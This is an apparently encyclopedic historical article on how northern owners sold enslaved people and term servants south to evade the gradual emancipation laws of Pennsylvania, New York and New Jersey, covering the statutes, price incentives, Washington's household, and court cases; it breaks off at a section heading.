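# Selling enslaved people south to evade northern gradual emancipation laws

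## Gradual emancipation and the profit in selling before the freedom date

Between 1780 and 1804, Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey each passed a gradual emancipation law, which ended slavery over decades. Each law declared children born to enslaved mothers after a set date free, but bound them to work for their mother's owner until adulthood. People born before that date remained enslaved. Slavery continued in the southern states, so a person whom a northern law would one day free could still be sold there for the price of someone enslaved for life. Some northern owners took or sent people south while they still could. All three states restricted the practice, with uneven results, and historians still disagree about how many people owners sold.

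The North had far fewer enslaved people than the South. According to the economic historian Jenny Bourne, fewer than a tenth of the half million people enslaved in the thirteen colonies at the time of the Revolution lived in the North. The 1790 census counted 21,193 enslaved people in New York, 11,423 in New Jersey and 3,707 in Pennsylvania. Vermont had ended slavery in 1777, when it became an independent republic. New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania chose to end it gradually, largely out of regard for owners' property. In *Freedom and Unfreedom in the "Garden of America"*, Gigantino (2010) describes New Jersey's long service requirement as a way of moving the cost of freedom from the owners to the enslaved and their children.

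### The three acts and the two statuses

Pennsylvania passed the first gradual emancipation law. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery* took effect on the day it passed, 1 March 1780. The vote was 34 to 21, according to the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's page of the same name. No child born in the state after that could be a slave, but a child who would have been one under the old rules had to serve the mother's owner until the age of twenty-eight. These children served on the same terms as indentured servants, with the same punishments, the same right to complain of ill-treatment, and the same "freedom dues", the goods or tools that a master owed a servant at the end of a term. Owners had until 1 November 1780 to record in a county register the name, age and sex of everyone they held for life, and anyone they left off became free.

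The Pennsylvania legislators expected owners to try to evade the act. They feared that employers would bring black workers into the state under very long contracts, which would be slavery by another name, so they capped such contracts at seven years, or at the age of twenty-eight for workers who began as minors. But they overlooked the possibility that owners would take enslaved people out of the state, and the act has no clause about it.

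New York followed nineteen years later with the New York State Legislature's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery* (1799). A child born to an enslaved mother after 4 July 1799 was free but had to serve the mother's owner until age twenty-eight if male and twenty-five if female. According to the New York State Archives, the legislature modeled the act on Pennsylvania's law and required the long service to appease owners by delaying their loss of labor. Owners had nine months to register each birth with the town clerk, for a fee of twelve cents, and the clerk's entry counted as evidence of the child's age. An owner who failed to register a birth paid five dollars, plus a dollar for each further month.

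The New Jersey Legislature's *An act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery* (1804) copied much of this wording but lowered the ages of freedom for children born after 4 July 1804 to twenty-five for men and twenty-one for women. It also stated that the right to a child's service passed to the owner's "executors, administrators or assigns", meaning heirs and buyers.

Of the three states, only New York later set a general date for freeing the people its first law had left in slavery. The New York State Legislature's *An Act Relative to Slaves and Servants*, passed on 31 March 1817, provided that everyone born before 4 July 1799 would be free on 4 July 1827. But it kept the old service ages for younger people already born, and shortened service to twenty-one years only for those born after it passed. A boy born in 1816 therefore owed service until 1844, seventeen years after the older generation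 was freed.

| State | Born after | Service until age | Earliest freedom date | Those born before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 1 March 1780 | 28 | 1808 | Enslaved for life |
| New York | 4 July 1799 | 28 (men), 25 (women) | 1827 (men), 1824 (women) | Enslaved for life, until the 1817 act set 4 July 1827 |
| New Jersey | 4 July 1804 | 25 (men), 21 (women) | 1829 (men), 1825 (women) | Enslaved for life |

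The acts left people born before the cut-off day enslaved for life. Those born later were term servants, who were free in law but bound to an owner until their freedom date, the day their service legally ended. Families often included both. Catherine, born in Hunterdon County, New Jersey, in 1789, was enslaved for life. Her son Bob, born in 1811, and her daughter Hannah, born four years later, were term servants, and by the ages in the act both were due their freedom in 1836. Catherine's owner sold her in February 1856, when she was sixty-seven, for twenty dollars, according to a bill of sale Gigantino found.

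In daily life the difference between the two was hard to see, and New Jersey's judges struggled to define a term servant. In 1818 the state's supreme court heard the appeal of Aaron, a twelve-year-old term servant whom a jury had convicted of murder, and held that his relationship to his owner was that of an apprentice to a master. In 1827 the same court considered who was entitled to the service of a girl named Betty. The chief justice rejected the comparison with apprentices because the 1804 act allowed holders to assign these servants to others, and the court likened transferring such a child to transferring land.

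Buyers and sellers had been acting on that view for years. Gigantino collected 289 separate advertisements offering black people for sale in New Jersey newspapers between 1804 and 1824, and 50 of them offered a freeborn child, alone or with a parent. In 1825 a seller assigned the twelve years of service that a girl named Harriet still owed. In 1805 a Newark owner advertised a boy and gave his date of birth as 16 May 1804. Buyers could tell from the date that he was enslaved for life, because he was born seven weeks too early to be covered by the new law.

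The price of a term servant reflected the freedom date. An owner in New Jersey could lawfully sell only the remaining years of service. A buyer in Louisiana or Alabama who ignored the date got the person's service for life and, if the person was a woman, her children too. Gigantino thinks term servants could easily lose their status once they were in slave territory.

### Southern demand

The southern market where these owners could sell grew quickly in the decades when the northern laws were taking effect. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which separated cotton fiber from seed, made the crop profitable across a huge inland region, and planters and speculators moved into what became Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana. By Bourne's figures, the enslaved population of the South rose from 654,121 in 1790 to 1,103,700 in 1810 and 1,509,904 in 1820. Most of that growth came from births, but planters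 on the new land wanted workers sooner than births could supply them.

Sugar pushed prices up further. Tocqueville, who travelled through the country in the 1830s, wrote in *Democracy in America* that sugar cane grew well only near the mouth of the Mississippi, and that enslaved people were very expensive in Louisiana because their labor earned owners more there than anywhere else. Since owners could take people there from every part of the Union, he reasoned, the New Orleans price raised prices in all the other markets.

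Meanwhile, the federal government banned the import of enslaved people from abroad from 1808. Planters in the lower Mississippi valley had faced a shortage earlier. In August 1804 Daniel Clark, who would become the Orleans Territory's first delegate to Congress, wrote to Jonathan Dayton, a senator from New Jersey, to ask whether Congress might lift its prohibition on the African trade there. After the 1808 ban, planters who wanted more enslaved workers had to get them from within the United States, mostly from Virginia, Maryland and their neighbors. The three northern states could add relatively few, since together they had held about 36,000 enslaved people in 1790. This was too few for northern sales to lower the southern price, however many owners sold.

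Northern owners could reach this market without being slave traders. Newark shoemakers had long sold shoes to planters, and one, Moses Combs, once sent a single $9,000 consignment south. Southern buyers met New Jersey businessmen at the Hunters and the Hounds, a Newark tavern. Family ties also linked the North and South. Young's *From North to Natchez during the Age of Gradual Abolition* describes well-connected northerners, many of them raised in households with unfree black servants, who moved to Mississippi as slavery waned in Pennsylvania and helped establish it there.

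### What the same person was worth in two places

There is little evidence on prices, and most of it concerns the people who commanded the highest prices. In New Jersey newspapers from 1804 to 1818, the highest asking price Gigantino found for a person enslaved for life was $300. The advertisement, from May 1816, offered a nineteen-year-old man, "smart, active", who could garden and had waited at table. Isaac Holmes, an English traveller who wrote about the New Jersey trade, thought such a man could bring up to $800 at auction in New Orleans.

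That leaves a gap of $500 before costs. It is based on one asking price and one traveller's upper figure, so it is better read as the gain on a good sale than as an average. Even so, it is too large to be explained by the cost of a sea passage. If anyone had been free to buy people in New Jersey and sell them in New Orleans, dealers would have bid up the New Jersey price until the difference was little more than transport and a normal profit. The most likely reasons this didn't happen are the legal barriers to taking people out of the state and some owners' reluctance to do it.

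Edgar McManus, a historian of slavery in New York, put the gain from smuggling an able-bodied person south at £40 after commissions, insurance and shipping. *The Economics of Emancipation* (Goldin, 1973) cites this figure to support the view that owners did smuggle people out. If McManus was counting in New York currency, at eight shillings to the dollar, £40 was $100. That is far below $500, partly because it is net of costs, and perhaps also because it dates from before the height of the cotton boom, as the use of pounds suggests.

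Owners could also make money without selling people south, by selling a person's remaining years of service to a neighbor or selling the person's freedom to their family. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in 1794 James Hazzard paid £100, more than a laboring man earned in a year, to free his seven-year-old daughter Patience, though she was not to be free until she was thirty. A desperate father could outbid a smuggler, but few families had £100.

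### The owner's calculation

For an owner who cared only about money, the choice came down to comparing two sums. The first is the value of keeping the term servant. Each year until the freedom date the servant's work brings in something more than the cost of food, clothing and shelter. Money due later is worth less than money in hand, so the owner discounts each year's earnings and adds them up. With net earnings of *R* dollars a year, a discount rate *r* and *T* years left, the value of keeping is

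*V* = *R*/(1 + *r*) + *R*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *R*/(1 + *r*)^*T*

Against this stands the value of a sale south. The buyer pays a lifetime price, from which the seller has to take the costs of transport and commission, leaving a net sum *S*. Where the sale is illegal there is also some chance *p* that the authorities find out. Suppose that discovery costs the owner the sale, the person and a fine *F*. Selling then pays when

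(1 − *p*) × *S* − *p* × *F* > *V*

or, rearranged, when the chance of detection is below (*S* − *V*)/(*S* + *F*).

The illustrative figures below assume net earnings of $30 a year, a discount rate of 10%, net sale proceeds of $600 and a fine of $250. There is some historical evidence for the first two. Goldin used 10% in her calculations because that appears to have been the rate of return on owning slaves. Agents for a Louisiana sugar plantation signed up at least eleven black New Yorkers in 1818 to work there for three to five years at $30 to $50 a year, presumably plus their keep. As a rough check, $30 a year for ever, discounted at 10%, is worth $300, which was the top New Jersey asking price.

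| Years to the freedom date | Value of keeping | Selling pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $184 | 49% |
| 5 | $114 | 57% |
| 3 | $75 | 62% |
| 1 | $27 | 67% |

An owner who sold someone ten years before their freedom date would therefore profit on average even if nearly half of all such sales were detected. With three years left, the authorities would have to detect more than six in ten to make the sales unprofitable on average. Those rates would be hard for any police force to achieve, and these states had nothing like a modern one.

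A heavier fine could in principle make up for a low rate of detection. But if the authorities caught only one seller in ten, the fine would have to be about $3,560, roughly fourteen times the one assumed here, to make the ten-year sale unprofitable on average.

Different assumptions change the thresholds but not the direction of the result. If the servant's labor earned the owner $50 a year after expenses, the thresholds would fall to about 34% with ten years left and 56% with three. The split of the profit matters more. If an owner sold to a dealer at the New Jersey price of $300, the dealer kept the extra profit from resale in New Orleans, and the fine still fell on the owner, he would gain by selling only if the chance of detection were below 21% with ten years left or 41% with three. This arrangement reduced the owner's incentive and increased the dealer's, which is a reason to expect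 such a trade to attract middlemen.

The calculation also leaves out nonfinancial considerations. Some owners had scruples, or neighbors whose opinion they valued, and a person facing sale could run away or raise the alarm. The calculation shows how strong the financial incentive to sell was, but not how many owners acted on it.

### Why the temptation grew as freedom came closer

The value of keeping a term servant fell every year and reached zero on the freedom date. The southern price did not fall with it, because the buyer was paying for a lifetime of labor, and for a young adult it might even be rising. Historians of slave prices define a "prime field hand", the most expensive kind of worker, as a person between eighteen and thirty. The freedom ages in the three acts all fall within that range, so the northern laws released people at about the age when planters would pay most for them.

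Small children cost more than they earned. New York and New Jersey let an owner give up a newborn within a year. The local overseers of the poor then took charge of the child, and the state paid for its keep, up to $3.50 a month in New York and $3 in New Jersey. Those limits, $42 and $36 a year, are a fair guide to what a young child cost. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, whose work Goldin draws on, estimated that girls began to earn more than their keep at about seven and a half and boys a year later.

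They also estimated that an owner had to hold a person from birth to the age of twenty-six to recover the full cost of raising them. Gigantino reports their calculation that New Jersey's lower ages of freedom cost owners there 4.7% of their investment. That figure is only a rough estimate, because the data behind the break-even age came from the South of 1850. Benjamin Covenhoven made a similar complaint before New Jersey's supreme court. He argued that he was entitled to more than twenty-one years of service from a girl named Agnus, since by that age she would not have repaid him for bringing her up.

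Engerman suggested to Goldin that legislators aimed for a freedom age that would make a newborn's future service worth about zero. A lower age would have led owners to leave infants to the parish, and a higher one would have made children serve longer than was needed to prevent this.

If that was the design, the owner's costs and gains balanced only when calculated at the child's birth. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar due in twenty-eight years is worth seven cents today, so at that point an owner lost little by giving up the years after twenty-eight. When the servant was twenty-five, the same dollar was only three years off and was worth seventy-five cents. The owner had already paid for the unprofitable years of childhood and now had only to compare a few more years of work with a large sum from a trader. An owner who had accepted the law calmly when it passed might see it quite differently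 twenty-five years later.

### Why owners sold people enslaved for life

Owners also sold south people enslaved for life, who had no freedom date for a sale to evade. In the illustrative figures, a term servant with three years left is worth $75 to keep and $600 sold south. Of the $525 gain, $225 comes from eliminating the freedom date, since the same person would be worth $300 in New Jersey if enslaved for life. The other $300 comes from higher prices in the South, and an owner could also make that part of the gain on someone enslaved for life. Where removal was lawful, the owner risked no penalty. Where it was illegal, selling would still be profitable if the chance of detection were below about 35%, assuming the same fine and losses as before.

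The emancipation laws gave owners another reason to sell slaves south. Tocqueville argued that once a state declared the children of slaves free at birth, a slave lost much of his market value because his descendants were no longer included in the sale, and the owner then had "a strong interest in transporting him to the South". His argument holds only for women, because children took their status from the mother and a man's price had never included his children. Fogel and Engerman accordingly place the owners' capital loss on women alone. In New Jersey after 1804, the future children of a woman of childbearing age would be term servants whose labor barely covered the cost of raising them, while a buyer in Mississippi would pay more for her because her children there would be slaves.

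Owners could also see further laws coming. Tocqueville noted in *Democracy in America* that the movement of enslaved people southward sometimes began before abolition, when abolition had become probable. A new law could free even people enslaved for life, so owners could not rely on keeping their value.

When New York passed its act of 1817, everyone whom state law had classed as enslaved for life had ten years and three months left to serve. On the figures used above, a worker worth $300 just before the act was worth about $184 to keep just after it, and less each year after that, while the price in New Orleans stayed the same. Goldin had no doubt that from then on the gains from evading New York's ban on selling enslaved people out of the state were great.

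## Pennsylvania: moving people across the border and the amendment of 1788

For the first eight years of gradual emancipation, Pennsylvania owners could legally sell people into the neighboring slave states of Maryland, Delaware and Virginia. The oldest term servants were eight in 1788, so anyone owners sold in these years must have been either a young child or enslaved for life.

### Births and visits

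The Pennsylvania General Assembly had promised freedom only to children "born within this state", so some owners sent pregnant women over the border until they had given birth. The baby was then a slave under the other state's law. To keep the child enslaved, the owner presumably had to leave or sell it outside Pennsylvania, because the 1780 act allowed no slaves in the state except those already on its register, visitors' servants and some seamen.

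The act also left a gap for visitors. People passing through Pennsylvania or staying there temporarily could keep their domestic slaves for up to six months, and members of Congress, foreign ministers and consuls could keep theirs for longer. The act did not specify whether the six months had to be continuous. If they did, a visitor could restart the count by briefly taking an enslaved person out of the state. Lawler notes in *Washington, the Enslaved, and the 1780 Law* that this was easy from Philadelphia, since New Jersey was only a mile away by boat, and he thinks many visitors may have used the loophole.

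The Pennsylvania Abolition Society was the main opponent of these practices. A group that included seventeen Quakers founded it in 1775, but it lapsed after four meetings. According to BlackPast's *The Founding of the Pennsylvania Abolition Society*, eighteen men revived it in 1784, and it had 82 members two years later. Tebbs (2025) lists sales to other states among the reasons for the revival. The society also took visiting slaveholders to court. *Letter from George Washington to Robert Morris* (April 1786) takes up the case of a Mr. Dalby of Alexandria, Virginia, who had to go to Philadelphia to answer a lawsuit over a man he claimed as his slave. Washington thought the society was treating strangers unjustly and acting "extremely impolitickly." In 1788 the society successfully petitioned the legislature to amend the 1780 act.

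### What the amendment required

The legislature passed the amendment on 29 March 1788. In its opening, the legislature blamed "ill disposed persons" for exploiting defects in the earlier law (full text in Encyclopedia Virginia, *An Act to Explain and Amend an Act*). The first clause denied the visitors' exception to anyone who lived in Pennsylvania or came intending to settle. Any slave such a person brought into the state became free immediately.

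The second clause covered term servants as well as people enslaved for life. It forbade owners to take them out of the state in order to change where they lived, or to keep a pregnant woman away until she had given birth. It also forbade owners to take out someone they had brought into Pennsylvania with the intention of bringing that person back once six months had passed since their first arrival.

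All these removals remained lawful if the person agreed. An adult had to consent in a private examination before two justices of the peace from his or her own city or county. For anyone under twenty-one, the justices also needed the consent of any living parents. They recorded this in a consent certificate and gave the person a copy stating his or her name, age, legal condition and home, the reason for the move and the destination. A term servant could in principle show this paper in Virginia to prove that his service had an end. The private examination let people answer out of their owner's hearing, but anyone who refused still had to go home with the owner.

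The legislators also required owners to register term servants, whom the 1780 register had left out. Owners had to report each child's name, age and sex on oath by 1 April 1789, or within six months of a later birth. Certified copies of the entries counted as evidence in court, so the register preserved proof of when a child was due to be freed, even after the child had changed hands.

The protection for families was weaker. From June 1788 owners could not move a husband and wife, or a parent and child, more than ten miles apart without consent. But this covered only children up to the age of four, so an owner could send a five-year-old anywhere in Pennsylvania without consent. The legislators wrote that they wanted to limit such separations only as far as they could "without prejudice" to owners.

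Anyone who took a black person out of the state by force or fraud, intending to sell or hold them as a slave or servant, faced a fine and hard labor, the harshest penalty for taking people away. The amendment also penalized fitting out slave ships in Pennsylvania ports. To publicize the act, judges had to have it read aloud in court at least twice in each of the next two terms.

| Offence | Penalty | Who received the money | What the person received |
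|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing a slave into the state to live | Loss of the slave | No fine | Freedom |
| Removal or sale out of the state without certified consent | £75 | Half to whoever sued, half to the poor of the person's home district | Nothing |
| Failure to register a term servant | Loss of the child's service | No fine | Freedom |
| Preparing a slave ship | £1,000 and the ship | Fine split between the state and whoever sued | Nothing |
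| Separating a family | £50 and costs | Half to whoever sued, half to the local poor | Nothing |
| Abduction by force or fraud | £100 and six to twelve months' hard labor | Overseers of the poor | Nothing |

Anyone could sue over a removal, and the reward was £37 10s. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Personal Liberty Laws* describes Pennsylvania's rules as an incentive for abolition societies to keep watch on owners. This incentive was needed because the people with the most reason to sue, those who had been removed, were usually out of reach in another state. Even those who returned could not always help the case, because the 1780 act barred slaves from testifying against free people.

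The amendment freed people whom owners had illegally brought into Pennsylvania or failed to register, but not people whom owners had illegally sent out. In those cases it fined the seller but did not cancel the sale. Pennsylvania could not have enforced a grant of freedom in Maryland or Virginia, but such a grant would have given the person a claim to make there and made buyers warier.

At Pennsylvania's rate of seven shillings and sixpence to the dollar, the £75 fine came to $200. The calculation in the previous section assumed that an owner who was caught also lost the person and the proceeds of the sale. If the owner lost only the fine, selling would often be profitable even if discovery were certain. In that calculation, an owner who sold a term servant ten years before the freedom date gained $416 over keeping the servant, which would leave $216 after the fine. But those prices come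 from the cotton boom. If the gain was closer to McManus's estimate for New York, about $100, the fine would have made selling unprofitable on average if owners had to pay it in more than half of cases. A fixed fine therefore deterred fewer sales as southern prices rose.

### Washington's household

The best-documented attempt to get around the six-month limit took place in President Washington's household. When the federal government moved to Philadelphia in 1790, George and Martha Washington brought eight enslaved people with them: Austin, Christopher, Giles, Hercules, Moll, Oney, Paris and Richmond. Northern Virginia Community College's *George Washington's Dilemma over Pennsylvania's Act for Gradual Abolition of Slavery* reproduces the letters in which Washington and his secretary, Tobias Lear, discussed how to keep the eight enslaved.

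On 5 April 1791 Edmund Randolph, the US attorney general, visited Martha Washington to warn her that the enslaved adults in her household might claim their freedom once they had been in Pennsylvania for six months. Three of his own slaves had told him that they would claim theirs the next day. Randolph had become a citizen of Pennsylvania so that he could practice in its courts. George Washington believed that his own case was different because he lived in Philadelphia only as a federal officer.

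Washington was not sure that the difference would protect him. In *Letter from George Washington to Tobias Lear*, dated 12 April, he told his secretary to take legal advice. If any of the enslaved people in the household could claim freedom, Lear was to send home to Virginia those whom Martha Washington did not want to keep. Washington wanted this done "under pretext that may deceive both them and the Public", and asked Lear to tell nobody but Martha. He also worried that he might have to pay for any who went free, because all of them except Hercules and Paris belonged to the estate of Martha's first husband.

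Randolph advised Lear that if the servants left Pennsylvania even "for a single day" before the six months ran out, the count would begin again when they returned. Lear reported on 24 April that Austin was already in Virginia visiting his wife and that Richmond would sail the next day. Martha Washington would take Oney and Christopher to Trenton, New Jersey, a trip she made from 17 to 19 May. Lear told the president that he would never have helped to "prolong the slavery of a human being" if he had not been confident that Washington would eventually free them.

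The plan for Hercules, the cook, went less smoothly. Someone apparently told him why the Washingtons wanted him to leave early. Lear wrote on 5 June that Hercules was mortified that anyone could doubt his loyalty, and that Martha Washington had let him stay until the six months were over to show that she trusted him. Hercules left for Virginia the next day. If the president was an ordinary visitor, Hercules may already have been legally free when he left, and so may Moll, who also stayed past the deadline. Lawler argues that Hercules missed his chance of freedom because he had not registered with the overseers of the poor, but the 1780 act does not require adults to register with them, and in Lear's account of Randolph's advice only those under eighteen had to apply to the overseers.

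The Washingtons made fourteen trips to Mount Vernon between March 1791 and October 1796 and used them to rotate enslaved people out of Pennsylvania. According to the Historical Society of Pennsylvania's *The PAS and American Abolitionism*, Washington moved nine people back and forth, and two people escaped.

### Did the rotation break the 1788 act?

On its face, the amendment seems to forbid what Washington did. It made the legality of removal depend on the owner's intention, and Washington stated his in his letter of 12 April. It also required the enslaved person's informed agreement before two justices, but Washington wanted to deceive the people he was removing, and the letters mention no such examination. The ban on taking people out and bringing them back after six months also seems to have been aimed at visitors, since slaves whom residents brought in were free on arrival.

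The amendment may not have covered the first trips, because it applied to a plan to bring someone back *after* six months had passed since their first arrival. Washington understood that the six months would end in late May, and Oney and Christopher were back from Trenton on 19 May. Hercules is a clearer case, because he left in June and Lear expected him to return with the president. The later rotations would also fall within the wording.

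The larger dispute is over who was exempt. The removal clause exempted people covered by "the last exception" in the tenth section of the 1780 act, but did not specify which exception that was. In *Commonwealth ex rel. Lewis v. Holloway* (1814), Chief Justice Tilghman of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania took this to mean the exception for members of Congress, foreign ministers and consuls. The president was none of these, so on this reading Washington owed £75 for each person he removed without consent. The legislature defeated an amendment that would have exempted federal officers from the 1780 law.

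Randolph evidently read the law differently. He knew about the consent rule, because he told Lear that once the overseers had bound a young person to a master, nobody could take that person out of the state without their agreement. Yet he saw no difficulty in removing servants who were still enslaved. He was not wholly reliable, since he also said that the six-month limit applied to members of Congress, whom the 1780 act plainly exempted.

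Two later decisions favored his view. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided *The Commonwealth v. Chambre* in 1794. A widow who had fled the revolution in St. Domingo had lived in Philadelphia for five months and three weeks with two enslaved women, Magdalen and Zare. She then took them to Burlington, New Jersey, supposedly to avoid the 1780 act, and they escaped back to Philadelphia. Their lawyers argued that "six months" meant lunar months, or only 168 days. The judges held that the legislature meant calendar months, found "nothing illegal, or improper" in what the widow had done, and returned the women to her. But the report does not discuss the 1788 amendment, and the widow had moved away and was not planning to bring the women back.

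The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania went further in *Respublica v. Richards* (1795). Toby, an enslaved man, had come to Philadelphia with a member of the Sevier family and run away shortly before they were due to leave. The Seviers had him taken across the river to New Jersey, where Samuel Richards, a relation by marriage, helped seize him and send him home. A second report of the case adds that one of the Seviers demanded Toby's pocket-book, which Toby said held his "freedom papers". The state prosecuted Richards for abduction. The judges told the jury that the abduction clause protected free people, not slaves, and that no Pennsylvania law stopped a visitor from sending his slave to another state and selling him there. The jury acquitted Richards.

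That remark would clear Washington, but it is hard to reconcile with Tilghman's reading nineteen years later. Neither case was about rotation, so neither settled the question. The textual argument against Washington seems stronger to me, at least for the later trips, though a Philadelphia court in the 1790s might well have found in his favor.

Nobody seems to have tested it. Lear reported that the Abolition Society had decided not to try to free slaves belonging to federal officers or members of Congress. William Lewis, the society's chief lawyer, was also the US attorney for Pennsylvania, and according to the editorial notes in Washington's published papers, he and the society's other leaders were anxious to avoid a clash with federal officials. Washington made Lewis a federal judge that July. The amendment relied on private people to sue, and the people best able to sue in this case had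 chosen not to.

Pennsylvania judges later ruled against rotation, holding that an owner who repeatedly moved an enslaved person in and out of the state for short stays could lose ownership of that person. The case involved a girl named Silva, whose mistress had held her in Pennsylvania from the spring of 1809 until August. In the opinion, which appears in the Historical Society of Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth v. Lambert Smyth*, the judge also examined a paper binding Silva to thirteen years' service. It had the same date as the deed that freed her, and under it she would receive only food, drink, washing and lodging. The legislature abolished the six-month allowance for visitors in 1847.

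### The society's cases and the sales that continued

The society's surviving papers name individuals more often than they give totals. The Historical Society of Pennsylvania's *Habeas Corpus Actions* lists fifteen cases or groups of cases between 1785 and 1810, most of them concerning people held illegally inside Pennsylvania. In the clearest attempt at removal, an owner who had brought a woman named Nancy from the Caribbean island of Santa Cruz put her in a boat in 1786 to send her back. The owner argued that the family had only been visiting. Another set of the society's papers, the Historical Society of Pennsylvania's *Actions Involving Illegal Enslavement*, includes the case of Isaac, a free man whom Daniel Richardson sold as a slave in the late 1790s. The fifteen entries cannot show how common removals were, because sales that nobody reported did not lead to cases.

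When the society's lawyers could not prove that someone was free, they sometimes bargained with the owner. In 1810 they arranged for James Grey to buy his liberty for $350 and for a woman named Hanah to buy hers for $250, with six months to pay. Both prices were higher than the $200 fine for selling a person out of the state.

Some people taken from Pennsylvania sued for their freedom in other states. *Spotts v. Gillaspie*, a Virginia freedom suit, concerned Susanna, who was born in the summer of 1786 to an enslaved woman named Hannah. Hannah had belonged to a Pennsylvania man named Gilcrist, who left her to his wife and then to his daughter and son-in-law. Susanna's claim rested on the 1780 act, and the judge saw no need to discuss the 1788 amendment.

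Owners kept selling people out of the state after the amendment, and in 1795 the society asked the legislature for a stricter law. In 1805 it announced that it would spend less effort on freeing people and more on helping those already free. Few slaves remained in Pennsylvania by then, but the first term servants were three years from their freedom dates, and owners had the most to gain by selling servants who were close to freedom. Traders from other states also used Pennsylvania as a route, and some from New Jersey were arrested near Reading in 1818.

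## New York: the export bans and the recovery of Sojourner Truth's son Peter

New York first restricted sales out of the state on 22 February 1788, five weeks before Pennsylvania amended its law. The legislators were aiming at dealers. Nobody in New York had a freedom date yet, because the state did not pass its gradual emancipation law until 1799. In 1801 the legislature also barred owners from sending enslaved people out of the state, setting a penalty of $250 and granting freedom to the person exported. In 1828 Isabella Van Wagenen, later known as the abolitionist Sojourner Truth, used New York's ban to recover her son Peter, whom a neighbor had sent to Alabama.

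### Which act first barred export

The state's earliest rule on the slave trade after independence was a clause in an act of 12 April 1785, which the New York Genealogical and Biographical Society cites by a title that begins with "a bounty on hemp". The clause banned selling anyone brought into New York after 1 June 1785 as a slave there. In 1788 the legislature combined its slavery laws into one act, which repeated this rule and added the first restriction on exports. Du Bois, in *New York State Bans the Slave Trade*, summarizes the new clause as a ban on buying slaves for removal to another state, with a penalty of £100.

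The clause's full wording appears in *Carney v. Hampton*, an 1825 freedom suit in the Court of Appeals of Kentucky. It applied to anyone who bought a slave, or received one as an agent, intending to take the person out of New York to be sold. Half of the £100 went to the state and half to whoever sued. The enslaved person became free immediately after the purchase.

The Kentucky suit arose from a sale in New York. Philip Lott, who lived there, sold a woman to General Matthews, a Georgia congressman, who took her home and gave her to his daughter. The daughter's husband later came to Kentucky and sold the woman. Her son, born long after she left New York, claimed that he was free because his mother had been free since Matthews bought her.

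The Kentucky judges accepted the principle behind this claim. If Matthews had bought the woman in order to resell her outside New York, she became free at once, and he could not undo that by changing his mind and giving her away. But the judges read the act as a ban on trade that did not stop Matthews from buying a slave for his daughter, or Lott from taking his own slave over the border and selling her there. They ordered a new trial because the lower court had told the jury that the gift decided the case, whatever Matthews had first intended.

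New York's legislators seem to have understood the act more broadly. In March 1790 they amended it because "many inconveniences" had arisen from "the prohibiting the exporting of slaves", and they let owners send slaves convicted of non-capital crimes out of the state. An owner who could already take his slaves south and sell them would hardly have needed this permission, though it would have helped one who wanted to sell to a dealer. The Kentucky judges did not discuss the 1790 amendment. Their reading fits the words of the 1788 clause better, so New York seems to have barred the export trade in 1788 and export itself on 8 April 1801.

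The 1801 act covered both people enslaved for life and term servants. The oldest term servants were then twenty-one months old, so New York had banned their export well before any of them neared a freedom date. The $250 penalty equaled the £100 in New York currency that dealers had risked since 1788. Because the legislature kept that amount when it revised the law in 1813, the penalty, like Pennsylvania's fine, deterred less as southern prices rose.

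### Who could still leave with an owner

The New York Legislature's *An Act Concerning Slaves and Servants*, passed on 9 April 1813, sets out the ban and its exceptions. The $250 penalty applied to anyone who exported a slave or term servant, tried to, or helped somebody else do it. Whoever sued kept half of the penalty, and that $125 was at least two and a half years' pay at the rates that agents for Louisiana sugar planters were offering black New Yorkers in 1818.

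Owners could still send convicts out of the state. If a court convicted a slave of a crime that did not carry death or life imprisonment, and certified that transportation was a suitable punishment, the owner could have the slave taken away, in addition to any other punishment the court imposed. The clause did not stop the owner from selling the person on arrival, so a conviction for theft could allow an owner to sell lawfully at southern prices. This gave owners a reason to bring charges, but they had to persuade a court both that the slave was guilty and that transportation was suitable. The clause did not apply to term servants. A slave whom the governor had pardoned on condition of leaving the state could also be sent away.

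An owner leaving New York permanently could take his slaves with him if he had lived in the state for ten years and owned them throughout. He had to prove this to a judge, mayor or recorder with two credible witnesses and obtain a licence. The ten-year requirement kept dealers from buying people in New York and then claiming to be emigrating with their households. The owner had to leave his term servants behind. New York did not require the slaves' consent, whereas Pennsylvania allowed a removal only with the person's recorded consent.

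The rule on journeys was easier to abuse. A New Yorker could take a slave or term servant on a trip to another part of the United States but had to bring the person back or pay the $250 penalty. He was excused if, within six months of his own return, he satisfied a judge that an "unavoidable accident" had kept him from bringing the person back, and his own oath could be enough. An owner who had sold a servant in Virginia could come home and swear that the servant had died on the road. That was perjury, but a prosecutor would have needed evidence from Virginia to prove it.

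The act also made a ship's captain liable for $250 for each slave he knowingly took on board for export without a licence, which gave him a reason to ask for one. Nobody had a similar duty to check on the roads into New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

### The Manumission Society's cases

Opponents of slavery founded the New York Manumission Society in 1785, and its members helped people sue under these laws. *Duely & Constantly Kept* (Folts, 2022), a history of the state's supreme court, describes one such suit. Abigail Knight was the slave of Miles Clossy, a dry-goods dealer who had recently moved to New York City from Philadelphia. Her lawyer, Peter Jay Munro, obtained a writ that put the question of her freedom to a jury. Robert Bowne, a Quaker member of the society, was among those who gave a bond for her appearance in court.

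Clossy did not attend the first trial, in April 1797. At a second trial in August, the jury found that Knight was a slave but awarded her $18 in damages, which the judges raised to $118. Knight still went free, because the 1788 act freed slaves who had been imported and sold in violation of it.

The society's minutes also record New Jersey slaves whom owners had reportedly sold across state lines in violation of New York law, according to the Northeast Slavery Records Index's *James Gigantino, The Ragged Road to Abolition (review)*. Some of these entries predate the 1799 act. The scope of the 1788 act's import clause was open to argument. In the New York Supreme Court's *Fish v. Fisher* (1800), Justice Radcliff began by asking whether the slave had been "brought into this state" within the meaning of the act. The Kentucky judges later remarked that New York's court had interpreted the act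 liberally, in favor of freedom.

Knight's import case was easier to bring than an export case because she was in New York City, where she could meet a lawyer and where her owner had a shop. The 1788 and 1801 acts also gave exported people a right to freedom, but to enforce it, either someone in New York had to notice the export or the exported person had to find a southern court willing to apply New York law.

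### Ten years' notice

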